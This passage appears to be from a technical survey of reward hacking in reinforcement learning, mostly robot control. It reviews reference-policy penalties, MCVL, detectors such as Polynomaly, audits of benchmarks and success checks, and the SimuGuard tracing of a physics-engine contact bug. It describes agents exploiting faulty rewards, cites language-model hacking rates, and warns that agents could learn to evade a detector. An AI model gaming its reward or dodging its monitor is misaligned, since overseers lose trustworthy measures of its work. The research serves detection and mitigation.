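Another way to limit an agent is to restrict how far it may depart from behaviour already known to be acceptable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied this approach with Pan and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators. They start from the observation that designers choose a proxy because it seems to work for ordinary behaviour. Among human drivers, for example, faster traffic usually means shorter commutes.

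Their definition uses a reference policy, such as a model of typical human driving, and measures the Pearson correlation r between the proxy reward and the true reward across the situations that policy encounters. A reward counts as a proxy only if r is above zero, which excludes rewards unrelated to the goal. A policy counts as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than the reference policy, so a small improvement over the reference doesn't count.

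The definition says nothing about situations that the reference policy never encounters, and there the two rewards can differ without limit. Human drivers almost never stop for good on a slip road, so the correlation contains no information about what happens when a car does. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the proxy return that grows as the agent visits situations that are rare under the reference policy. They prove that

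true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)),

where both gains are relative to the reference policy and measured in standard deviations. The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the two policies differ in the situations they visit and what they do there. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1.44, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.72)/0.8 = 0.35. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, and the designer has no guarantee of any improvement.

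The χ² divergence becomes large when the new policy spends much more time than the reference policy in a rare situation. If the reference policy spends 0.1% of its time in some situation and the new policy spends 50%, the ratio is 500, and this situation adds about 250 to χ². The more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio, so the same situation adds only about 3.

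Developers of language models usually penalise differences between the actions that the trained policy and a reference policy would choose in the same situation, but this can miss an exploit made of many small changes. For example, if an agent gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy every five minutes, no single dose is unusual, but over hours the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise differences in how often the two policies reach each situation, so the agent is penalised for this drift.

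The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on choices | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and choices | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the agents did far worse than the reference policy. In traffic, the self-driving cars blocked the slip roads, the same exploit Pan and colleagues had found. With the penalty on situations, agents that never received the true reward came fairly close to those that trained on it. The insulin result isn't a replication, because Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two rewards, using the cost of treatment as the proxy and the patient's health as the true reward.

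These results show the penalty at its most effective, since the table reports the best-performing penalty strength for each method. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* notes that nobody can select the strength by true reward when the true reward is unknown. It also found that the trained agents still visited some situations that never occurred under the reference policy. A separate neural network estimates how unusual each situation is, and in the original experiments it was trained too little to be accurate. Training it longer greatly reduced these visits.

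### Exploits planted on purpose

In most experiments, nobody knows in advance which flaw the agent will find. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) instead added a known flaw to each of three standard tasks. They trained TD3, a common algorithm for continuous control, on the flawed rewards and measured the true reward, which excludes the bonuses the flaws added.

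| Task | Condition for the bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, the two-joint arm | the fingertip stays in one small region for 15 steps in a row | 50 points, once |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | contact force above 400 and speed above 3.5 | 10 times the contact force |
| HalfCheetah | front tip below −0.23 metres and speed above 6 | 1 point per millimetre below zero |

The bonus in Reacher imitates a hidden button that tampers with the reward, and the other two imitate sensors that fail under stress. All three bonuses are very large compared with the ordinary rewards. An arm that stays 20 centimetres from its target for a whole 50-step episode loses only 10 points for distance, so it can ignore the target and still gain more from the button than it loses. The ant earns about 3.5 points per step for running at the threshold speed, but at least 4,000 for a step that triggers the bonus.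 The cheetah earns about 6 points for its speed and at least 230 for triggering the sensor fault.

In Reacher, TD3 consistently found the button when a target appeared inside the hidden region. The arm went there for the ordinary reward, held still as intended and received 50 points. An arm that couldn't yet hold still on a target would have been unlikely to find the button. Random movements rarely triggered the flaws in Ant and HalfCheetah either, because those flaws require speed, so TD3 presumably found them only after it had learned to run. This kind of threshold is easier to understand than the one at the highway merge, because the flaw is there from the beginning and the agent has to become good at the intended task before it can reach it.

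The ant trained on the flawed reward ended up with less true reward than one trained without the bonus. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that chasing hard impacts doesn't lead to a stable gait.

The MCVL method selects the experiences the agent learns from. It first trains a reward predictor on experience without exploits, and for these three tasks, experience from random movements was enough. When a later reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the method makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both copies using the agent's current estimates of reward and future return. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the method discards that experience and restarts the episode.

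For the arm, the copy that learned from the button would spend its time there, but the current estimates still assign value to being near the target, so the method rejects the experience. On all three tasks, agents with MCVL did about as well as agents that trained on the true reward, although the cheetah's average was slightly lower. Training took 1.8 times as long for the arm, 3 times for the ant and 4.2 times for the cheetah.

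Opryshko and colleagues also tested a much simpler method. They stopped updating the reward predictor after the random movements and trained an agent on its predictions, without rejecting anything. This matched training on the true reward in all three robot tasks, so comparing copies added little there. However, the simpler method was slightly less reliable. In one run, the ant exploited errors in the predictor, and the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while the true reward collapsed.

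Both methods rely on the original reward being sound wherever the agent first learns it. An agent that had learned the first bicycle reward from experience would rate riding in circles highly. MCVL also runs its comparison only when the reward differs from the prediction by more than a set amount, and the planted bonuses were large. A small contact error that adds a fraction of a point per step might never trigger the comparison.

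Opryshko and colleagues compared their approach with a penalty for leaving a reference policy, and argue that sometimes no penalty strength works. For example, a reference policy might earn 10 points, the intended behaviour 20 at a distance of 5 from the reference, and an exploit 50 at a distance of 6. The intended behaviour then beats the reference only if the penalty is below 2 points per unit of distance, and beats the exploit only if it is above 30. In a grid world with a switch that falsifies the reward, they found no workable strength in any of ten runs. In another grid world, a workable strength existed in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on how they measured distance and randomised the policies. They calculated these scores for finished policies and didn't train agents with the penalty, so the results don't contradict the successes in traffic and insulin dosing. The penalty helps when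 the exploit is much further from the reference policy than the intended behaviour is.

### From small networks to today's robot policies

Modern robot policies are far larger than the networks Pan and colleagues trained. The policy in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments has 251.7 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. There is little evidence, however, that their larger size makes these policies exploit faulty rewards more.

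Parameter count is an unreliable measure of capability. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a network with 4 wide layers had about 35 million parameters, and one with 32 narrow layers had about 2 million. Yet on the humanoid, doubling the depth of a narrow network from 4 layers to 8 improved performance more than making a 4-layer network eight times as wide. A threshold measured in parameters for one design therefore can't be used to predict the threshold for another.

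Language models show no consistent trend with size either. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models exploited their rewards less, although the best combination, a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward and clean data, still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained to answer medical questions using scores from a weak automatic grader. The share of newly awarded credit that stronger graders considered undeserved rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes, though the larger models gave better answers overall. Because these models produce text, the results are only indirect evidence about robots, but they rule out a general law that larger models exploit more.

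Pan and colleagues' agents learned only from reward, whereas a modern robot policy usually imitates demonstrations first. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) credits this stage with making a sparse reward workable. Its robots succeed when one object touches another without touching the table or the robot. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) says that later training often includes imitation terms or limits on behaviour, which keep the policy near the demonstrations much as Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty does. These restraints are optional, and Li and colleagues had removed one before their robot began pushing the can.

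A policy that starts out competent is less likely to need a strange trick to earn its first reward, but it may already make mistakes that a faulty reward will reinforce. In a second task, Luo and colleagues trained a policy to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. The policy initially chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the right cube. They tested three arrangements of the cubes with the same visual reward model, Robometer. In one, stacks with the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% during training, while in the other two, training eliminated them. Luo and colleagues had correctly predicted which arrangement would fail by examining the policy's attempts before training. Network size can't explain the difference because it was the same throughout.

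The 2022 finding most likely to carry over is that a reward can look harmless until the agent becomes able to exploit it. The planted flaws in Ant and HalfCheetah show how that can happen. No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether a larger robot policy exploits a given reward more than a smaller one. Researchers would need to train several sizes of the same pretrained policy on one faulty reward, starting from similar rates of success and of each mistake. Otherwise, they couldn't separate the effect of size from differences in the policies' initial behavior.

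## Detection: telling an unintended solution from a good score

While an agent trains, its designer usually follows the training curve, a graph of the agent's return. This is the proxy return, so the curve rises both when the agent gets better at the task and when it gets better at exploiting the reward. In the video game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true rewards rose together early in training, but later the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell. In their pandemic simulator, they gave the agent better information by testing more of the simulated population, and its proxy reward hardly changed while its true reward fell slightly.

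A sudden jump in the proxy return isn't a reliable warning of an unintended solution. Pan and colleagues saw such jumps at phase transitions, but Wang and colleagues' robots also improved suddenly when their networks became deep enough to reach the goals they were given.

A designer who can measure the true reward in a few trial runs can't rule out reward hacking by checking that it correlates with the proxy. Pan and colleagues computed this correlation over 30 runs of each policy they examined, and in most cases it was clearly positive, even for policies that were hacking the reward. The correlation compares runs of one policy with each other, so it doesn't reflect a change that affects all of them. Suppose three runs of an early policy have proxy returns of 10, 11 and 12 and true returns of 5, 6 and 7. If a later policy gets 20, 21 and 22 on the proxy and 1, 2 and 3 on the true reward,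 the correlation is perfect for both policies.

To tell a hack from an improvement, the designer needs information other than the score, such as a viewer's judgement, a policy already known to be acceptable, examples labelled by experts, or explicit rules about what counts as success.

### Videos and separate measurements

Watching recordings requires the least preparation, because people can recognise many failures that they didn't predict. In one version of Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running. Judging by their scores, these agents seemed to be flying excellently, but anyone watching would have seen that the plane wasn't moving.

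Viewers can miss rare behaviour. If a policy uses an exploit in 2% of its episodes, someone who watches 20 random recordings has a 67% chance of missing it (0.98²⁰). With 100 recordings, the chance is still 13%.

A program can log separate measurements in every episode, however many there are. At the highway merge, a log of commuting times would have revealed the stopped car, which the average speed did not. However, somebody has to choose what to log. General quantities such as contact forces, energy use and torso height are easy to record and may reveal a trick that nobody anticipated, but they can be hard to interpret, as the box movements were in the hide-and-seek experiments.

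Both methods can miss very short events. Zhou and colleagues point out that a video shows the can flying but not what launched it, because a contact artifact lasts a single physics step. A step in their simulations takes 4 milliseconds, while a video at 25 frames per second captures one frame every 40 milliseconds. A log written once per action can also miss the event, because one action spans tens of physics steps. Recording the largest force since the previous entry would catch it with little overhead.

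Other exploits last long enough to notice but are out of sight. A second camera would probably have shown that the robot hand only seemed to grasp its object, but not that the robot scratching a patient's itch used excessive force.

### Comparing a new policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues wanted a detector that works without the true reward and without a person watching. They built Polynomaly, a test for such detectors, from policies they had trained in the traffic and pandemic simulators. Each detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not optimal, and must classify a new policy as acceptable or problematic. The trusted policies had small or medium-sized networks, because small networks in these simulators earned a reasonable true reward without reward hacking.

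Their own detectors measure how differently the two policies would act. The program runs the new policy and stops at regular intervals, every ten steps in traffic and every step in the pandemic. At each stop it works out how likely each action is under the new policy, p(a), and under the trusted policy, q(a), in the state the new policy has reached. One way to compare them is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define as

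H = ½ ∫ (√p(a) − √q(a))² da.

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For two bell curves with the same spread σ and centres a distance d apart, it equals 1 − exp(−d²/(8σ²)).

Suppose the trusted policy would accelerate along the slip road at 1 metre per second squared on average, with a spread of 0.5. A new policy with the same spread is at a distance of 0.12 from the trusted one if it accelerates at 0.5 metres per second squared on average, and 0.86 if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared on average.

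A traffic run of 270 steps yields 27 distances. The detector reduces them to one score, either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest), and flags the policy if the score exceeds a threshold. The range picks out brief departures from the trusted policy, and the mean picks out lasting ones. For example, if all 27 distances are 0.3, the mean is 0.3 and the range is 0. If three are 0.9 and the other 24 are 0.05, the mean is only 0.14 but the range is 0.85.

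The next table gives two measures of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a random problematic policy gets a higher score than a random acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. F-1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of problematic policies that the detector flags:

F-1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Pan and colleagues report the F-1 at the best possible threshold. The last column gives the F-1 of a "detector" that flags every policy.

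| Task and fault in the proxy | Problematic policies | AUROC, mean | AUROC, range | Best F-1 | F-1 if all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Merge, speed measured only nearby | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Merge, speed instead of commuting time | 7 of 23 | 55.4% | 71.4% | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
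| Pandemic, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 59.5% | 88.1% | 0.92 | 0.63 |

Neither score works in every case. The mean does about as well as guessing in the task where larger networks stopped the car before the merge, and the range does about as well as guessing when the proxy measured speed only near the merge. A third detector used the mean of another distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and did slightly worse than guessing on the pandemic task (45.2%).

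Some of the F-1 figures make the detectors look better than they are. In the first task, no detector beat flagging every policy. The samples are also tiny. Seven problematic and three acceptable policies give only 21 pairs to compare, so the gap between 81.0% and 76.2% comes from a single pair.

The labels are reasonable but depend partly on the experimenters' judgment. One experimenter labelled each policy by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies, and the team left out ambiguous policies, which a detector would have to handle in practice.

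Even a perfect measure of distance from the trusted policy could not separate hacks from good new strategies. The trusted policy is only moderately good, so a better policy must act differently somewhere. A car that brakes briefly to let a lorry pass and then merges smoothly may, while braking, differ as much from the trusted policy as a car that brakes and never merges. If engineers had compared Gran Turismo Sophy with an ordinary good driver, the agent's skids over the grass would probably have raised its distance score, although expert drivers admired them.

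The comparison can also fail because the program evaluates the trusted policy in states that the new policy has reached, some of which the trusted policy may never have encountered in training. Its actions there may be arbitrary, so a large distance doesn't necessarily mean that the new policy is at fault. Like a penalty on individual choices, the comparison can miss an exploit made of many small departures, such as slightly low insulin doses.

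Pan and colleagues suggest using detectors in training to discourage flagged behaviour, but warn that the agent would then optimise against the detector. It could learn to keep using the exploit without being flagged.

### Detectors tested against expert labels

In a larger study, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested detectors on episodes that experts had labelled, and report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for reinforcement learning. The study took this title in a January 2026 revision that also covers language models. The first version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, appeared in July 2025 with the same figures and describes how the team obtained them.

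The study covered 15,247 episodes from 15 environments: five Atari games, four MuJoCo robots (HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant), three grid worlds and three environments built to provoke hacking. The agents were trained with five learning algorithms. Six detectors examined each episode, and a weighted vote combined their results. One detector compared the ratio of proxy to true reward with its usual value. Another checked for a drop in the correlation between the two rewards. The other four checked for unusual sequences of actions, extreme scores, strange patterns in the reward, and interference with the code that computes it.

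The first two of these detectors need the true reward, and they cover the categories that made up 71% of the hacks experts identified. A designer who can measure the true reward in every episode has much less need for a detector, because a fall in the true reward already reveals the problem. The July 2025 version also includes a neural network that flags unusual sequences of states, actions and rewards, with 72.4% precision and 67.1% recall. These figures may be a better guide to how well detection can work without the true reward.

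Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and found hacking in 21.3% of them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.847, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. This is good evidence that they applied similar standards, but it doesn't show that the standards were right. For the MuJoCo robots, the true objective was energy efficiency. The usual HalfCheetah task is to run as fast as possible, so a fast, wasteful runner could count as a hack here and as a success elsewhere. The 16.2% hacking rate for MuJoCo therefore depends heavily on the choice of true objective, as does the comparison with Atari, where the objective was completing the game and the experts found hacking in 28.7% of episodes.

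The detectors themselves labelled the other 13,091 episodes, and an episode counted as a hack if at least three of the six flagged it. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular and calculate precision and recall only from the expert labels. But they also used the 2,156 expert-labelled episodes to choose the detectors' thresholds, so accuracy may be lower on new tasks. The first version of the paper is also inconsistent about these labels, since it describes all 2,156 episodes as free of hacking when explaining the neural network.

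A separate experiment varied the reward in 600 training runs across five purpose-built environments. Dense rewards reduced the frequency of hacking by 18.7% compared with sparse ones. Rewards that agreed closely with the true objective reduced it by 31.2%, and complicated rewards raised it by 9.4%.

The result on density may not contradict Riedmiller and colleagues' advice to reward only the finished task. The experiment varied density and agreement with the true objective separately, but in practice, adding guiding terms often changes both. For example, the grasping reward made Popov and colleagues' reward denser, but it also gave the arm points for an upside-down brick. Dense rewards may well be safer when the guiding terms are accurate, but accurate terms are difficult to design. The detector might also have contributed to the difference between dense and sparse rewards, because a sparse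 reward is zero at most steps, which makes the ratio of proxy to true reward erratic.

### When most flags are wrong

A detector's precision also depends on how common hacks are. Suppose a laboratory trains 1,000 policies, of which 5% are hacks. Its detector has 80% recall and wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable policies.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 40 | 10 | 50 |
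| Acceptable policies | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct. The other 95 are acceptable policies flagged by mistake. Acceptable policies are so much more common than hacks that a tenth of them is more than four fifths of the hacks.

The same calculation applies to the stress-test study, where hacks made up 21.3% of the labelled episodes. The detector's precision and recall imply false alarms in about 6% of the other episodes. If hacks made up 5% of episodes and the detector's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, its precision would fall from 78% to about 41%. If they made up 1%, it would fall to about 12%. In Polynomaly, 38 of the 74 policies were problematic, so its F-1 scores would drop even further where hacks are rare.

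Such a detector can still save work. In the example, checking the 135 flagged policies by hand would find 40 of the 50 hacks, while checking 135 random ones would find about seven. If a second detector had the same accuracy and made independent mistakes, about 77% of the policies flagged by both would be hacks. Two detectors that both compare actions with a trusted policy would tend to raise the same false alarms, so it would be better to pair one of them with a different kind of check, such as one on contact forces.

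### Scores that a simple policy can match

Researchers can examine the benchmark itself instead of one policy at a time. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited five widely used sets of simulated tasks. One was LIBERO, on which 79 papers reported results in March 2026 alone. Its tasks come with written instructions, and people take a high score as evidence that a robot understands those instructions.

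To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained a deliberately limited policy with about 90 million parameters. It had no language encoder and no earlier training on robot data. Except on SimplerEnv, they replaced any instruction with a code for the task, so the policy couldn't use what the words meant.

| Benchmark | Limited policy | Best reported |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, four sets of tasks | 92.4–100% | 98.8–100% |
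| CALVIN, tasks completed out of 5 in a new scene | 3.24 | 4.78 |
| SimplerEnv | 0% | 97.9% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, standard scenes | 60.4% | 95.8% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |

On LIBERO, the limited policy came within one percentage point of the record on three of the four sets. On CALVIN, it matched some widely used policies but not the best. The other three benchmarks showed no such shortcut. These policies learned by imitation, so they weren't exploiting a reward, but their designers face the same problem because two very different abilities can produce the same score. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a high LIBERO score can't establish that a policy has understanding, but they don't conclude that other high-scoring policies lack it.

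Jiang and colleagues also changed details of the tasks while staying within the range of the training data. In CALVIN's standard test, the blocks always start in the same positions. When they varied the positions, the average number of tasks that one policy completed fell from 4.17 to 3.14. In a SimplerEnv block-stacking task, they put the lower block on a support instead of the table, and the policies with the highest scores did much worse. The benchmark has a single fixed camera, from which height is hard to judge, so these policies may have learned to act as if every block sits on the table. This kind of test can reveal a hidden assumption that nobody guessed in advance, provided the change happens to violate it.

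### Checking the success checks

A policy can also get a high score because the check for success is wrong. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for such mistakes with a system called SimAudit. A language model reads a task's instruction and the code that checks for success, and proposes situations in which the code's result would not match the instruction. It then writes a program that creates each situation in the simulator and runs the original check. A separate vision-language model, which never sees the code, judges from pictures whether the robot has followed the instruction.

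The language model proposed 568 situations across 142 tasks. The check behaved as the model had predicted in 183 of them. Visual review and removing duplicates left 61 distinct mistakes in 49 tasks.

| Benchmark | Accepts a failure | Rejects a success |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 |

In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to place an object on a stand. The success check requires the object to be within 3 centimetres of the stand horizontally and both grippers to have received the command to open. It counted a computer mouse as placed while the robot was still holding it 21 centimetres above the stand, because the grippers had received the command but the fingers hadn't yet opened. In another task, lifting a bottle 3 centimetres counted as shaking it.

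If designers use such a check as a sparse reward, an agent can earn full reward for these unfinished actions. The opposite mistake is to penalise acceptable novel solutions. One check rejected a robot's attempt even though the robot had picked up two bottles as instructed, because the check also required the bottles to be at the centre of the table, which the instruction didn't mention.

SimAudit found situations that a robot could reach, not ones that trained policies had sought out. To measure how much the mistakes mattered, Song and colleagues repaired the checks and scored the same attempts by published policies with both versions. The two versions disagreed on up to 9.1% of a policy's attempts. The repaired checks measure whether the fingers still press on the object, instead of reading the command. They also require success to last for one second, so a toppling stack of blocks no longer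 counts.

### Successes that break a safety rule

Even a correct check of the final result doesn't show how the robot achieved it. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety rules to LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 without changing the tasks or their success checks. The eight groups of rules limit how hard the arm or a held object may press on furniture, the largest force in any contact, how far other objects may move, how much a held object may tilt or slip, the torque in each joint, and contact between parts of the robot.

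For example, one rule limits contact force to 200 newtons, and another limits the movement of objects that aren't part of the task to 5 millimetres. Each rule applies only where it makes sense, so the 15-degree limit on tilt doesn't apply to putting a bottle in a wine rack, because the bottle has to tilt to go in.

Fifteen of the 18 policies tested on LIBERO succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, yet each of these broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of its attempts. One policy succeeded in 97.6% of attempts and broke a rule in 18.0%. Because it failed in only 2.4% of attempts, at least 15.6% of its attempts succeeded while breaking a rule. On RoboCasa-365, 38% to 56% of each policy's successes broke a rule.

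Fan and colleagues also report the share of all attempts that are both successful and unsafe. This measure can make a weak policy look better than it is, because failed attempts don't count towards it. OpenVLA-7B had the lowest share on LIBERO, 10.8%, partly because many of its unsafe attempts failed. Dividing the share by the success rate avoids this problem by giving the fraction of successes that are unsafe. If 80 of 100 attempts succeed and 40 of those break a rule, 40% of all attempts are successful and unsafe, but half of the successes are unsafe.

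A rule violation isn't necessarily dangerous or an exploit. Nudging a neighbouring cup by 6 millimetres counts as a violation, but it may just be clumsiness. Fan and colleagues took the force limit from a standard for robots that work near people, although there are no people in these simulations. They therefore also score the severity of each violation, from 0 at the limit to 1 at a fixed higher value, which is 400 newtons for contact forces. A force of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1. Ranking policies by this score gives a different order from ranking them by their number of unsafe successes.

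The rules can also improve a policy. When Fan and colleagues used their safety labels to train one policy further, the share of its attempts that broke no rule rose from 85.0% to 90.8%. But once a rule is used in training, it becomes part of the proxy. A policy that learns to press with 199 newtons passes the same test as one that learns to be gentle, so to tell them apart, the designer needs a measurement that wasn't used in training.

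## Explanation: finding out what the agent exploited

After a viewer or detector flags an odd behaviour, the designer has to find its cause before choosing a fix. This involves three separate questions: which feature of the reward or the world the behaviour depends on, why the agent learned it, and what the policy's network computes while the agent acts. In hide-and-seek, for example, agents could ride a box because a rule let them push themselves along in mid-air, but that doesn't explain why the seekers discovered this so late.

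Intervention gives the strongest evidence of what a behaviour depends on. The researcher changes one thing, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the behaviour still occurs or still succeeds. Luo and colleagues did this when they reset the upper drawer before scoring each attempt.

### Tracing the flying can

Zhou and colleagues traced the can that shot out of a basket at 22 metres per second to a single constant in the physics engine. Their tool, SimuGuard, attaches to a benchmark's own evaluation program. Before each physics step it records the commands to the robot's motors, and after the step it records the position and velocity of every object and the depth and impulse of every contact. This adds roughly 10 milliseconds of computing per step in the simulator that RoboTwin uses. The recording doesn't alter the simulation. In one check, all 59 tracked objects followed identical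 paths with and without it.

The program then searches the recording for contact artifacts in three stages. It starts by selecting objects that touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, are moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one 4-millisecond step. It keeps those that travel at least 4 centimetres in the next 240 milliseconds and either fly free or keep colliding violently with their container.

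A bottle dropped into a bin can meet all these conditions, so the next stage removes motion that gravity can explain. An object that falls from rest through a height Δz reaches a speed of √(2gΔz), where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. For a 5-centimetre drop, this is about 1 metre per second. The program keeps an event only if the object's peak speed is more than 1.5 times the free-fall speed. The can would have had to fall almost 25 metres to reach 22 metres per second. On 60 episodes that people had labelled, the program's results matched the labels in 39 episodes without this stage and 58 with it.

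The last stage removes motion that the robot passes on through another object. If the robot shoves a basket across the floor, the bread inside moves too. The program therefore discards an event unless the object moved at least 1.5 times as fast as anything that had just touched both it and the robot.

Five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips from the can task to be physically implausible. They judged none of the 20 deliberately difficult, artifact-free clips to be implausible. The detector did much worse on the RoboLab and RoboDojo benchmarks, where fewer than a third of the flags that people checked were correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore use it to choose episodes for people to review.

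### The same episode with one change

To find the cause of an artifact, SimuGuard replays the episode. It rebuilds the scene from its random seed and applies the recorded motor commands, starting at the first physics step. The policy does not run during the replay, so any difference from the recording must come from whatever the researcher changed.

This works only if an unchanged replay matches the recording exactly. The physics engine, PhysX, can't restore a saved state exactly once objects are touching, and the replayed and recorded paths then drift apart by millimetres or centimetres. SimuGuard therefore starts every replay from the beginning. It also has to restore some values outside the physics. For example, RoboTwin's success checks use how far the robot has commanded its gripper to open, and restoring that value increased the number of bowl-stacking replays that gave the original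 result from 7 of 12 to all 12. In a larger check, 96 replayed failures matched their recordings bit for bit over 2.4 million steps.

Zhou and colleagues then changed one setting at a time, starting a tenth of a second before the artifact. The table covers the task of placing a can in a basket.

| Change | Can's median peak speed afterwards | Failures that became successes |
|---|---|---|
| Engine may separate overlapping objects at no more than 1 m/s | 1.39 m/s | 18 of 21 |
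| Can ten times as heavy | 3.72 m/s | 14 of 21 |
| Contact solver runs more iterations | 11.20 m/s | 12 of 21 |

The simulated can flew off even when the researchers made it heavier than its original 10 grams or ran the solver for longer. This counts against two plausible explanations, that the can was too light and that the solver stopped too early. Both changes still turned many failures into successes, probably because a can thrown at a different speed or angle sometimes lands back in the basket. Counting only successes could therefore have made both look like partial causes. As a control, the researchers also applied the speed limit to 133 episodes without an artifact, and no outcome changed.

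The speed limit explained how the engine threw the can, but not why it was separating objects that didn't overlap. PhysX typically calculated a 21.5-millimetre overlap between a piece of the can and a piece of the basket. In the episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, those two pieces were typically 15 millimetres apart at the start of the step, and the can moved less than 1 millimetre during it. Removing a 21.5-millimetre overlap in 4 milliseconds requires a speed of about 5.4 metres per second, close to the observed velocity change of 4.4 metres per second.

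The researchers next ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on the recorded positions, and it returned the same false contacts. To find the distance between two shapes, this code works with triangles and rejects any that it classes as degenerate, meaning too flat to use. In version 5.3.1, it rejects a triangle with corners a, b and c if

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³,

with lengths in metres. The left side is four times the square of the triangle's area, so the rule also rejects well-shaped triangles that are merely small. For a right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres, the left side is 0.018⁴, or about 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, and the threshold is about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. The thin wall of the basket consists of pieces about this size. After rejecting such a triangle, the code can stop early with the wrong closest points, from which the engine then calculates an overlap.

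Version 5.4.0 lowers the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶. Such a triangle passes this threshold unless its sides are shorter than about a third of a millimetre. With the new threshold, the code returned none of the 20 false contacts the researchers had traced and kept all four real ones they checked. They then changed only this constant inside the simulator.

| Test | Original threshold | Smaller threshold |
|---|---|---|
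| Scripted demonstration, can in basket: artifacts | 18 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Scripted demonstration, three bowls: artifacts | 6 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| LingBot-VA, five container tasks: artifacts | 12 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| LingBot-VA, five container tasks: successes | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| HyVLA, five container tasks: artifacts | 40 of 300 | 1 of 300 |
| HyVLA, five container tasks: successes | 269 of 300 | 290 of 300 |

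LingBot-VA is a policy that predicts future video along with its actions, and HyVLA is a vision-language-action model. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 719 of 780 attempts with the smaller threshold and 721 with the original one, so the repair hadn't made tasks easier in general.

### From a faulty engine to an exploiting agent

The false contact mostly hurt the policies in these tests, and they weren't exploiting it. In the main audit of the five container tasks, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained an artifact. RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which use the exact position of every object, failed in the same way. The artifacts occasionally helped, though. LingBot-VA also had 19 successes that contained one, and 10 of these failed when Zhou and colleagues replayed them with the speed limit.

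Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) write in *ConCent* that reinforcement learning in simulation often exploits unrealistic contacts and produces policies that fail on real robots. To prevent this, they record which surfaces touch, and in what order, during one real demonstration, then reward the simulated robot for reproducing that sequence.

SimuGuard's method would also work on an exploit, because it separates what the policy did from what the solver did. If a walker seems to gain speed from false contacts caused by a solver fault, a researcher can replay its motor commands with the fault removed. If the extra speed disappears, and the same change doesn't affect ordinary walking, the extra speed depended on the fault.

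During a replay, however, the robot can't react to the change. Letting the policy act again solves this, but the new episode no longer matches the old one step by step. A repair can also disturb legitimate behaviour. When Zhou and colleagues kept the speed limit on for whole episodes, LingBot-VA's success rate on another basket task fell from 90% to 50%, although only two of the 20 original episodes had contained an artifact. A lower score after a repair is therefore weak evidence of an exploit unless a policy known not to use the exploit scores as well as before. Only further training can show whether the agent would find another exploit after the repair.

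### Which part of the reward made it pay

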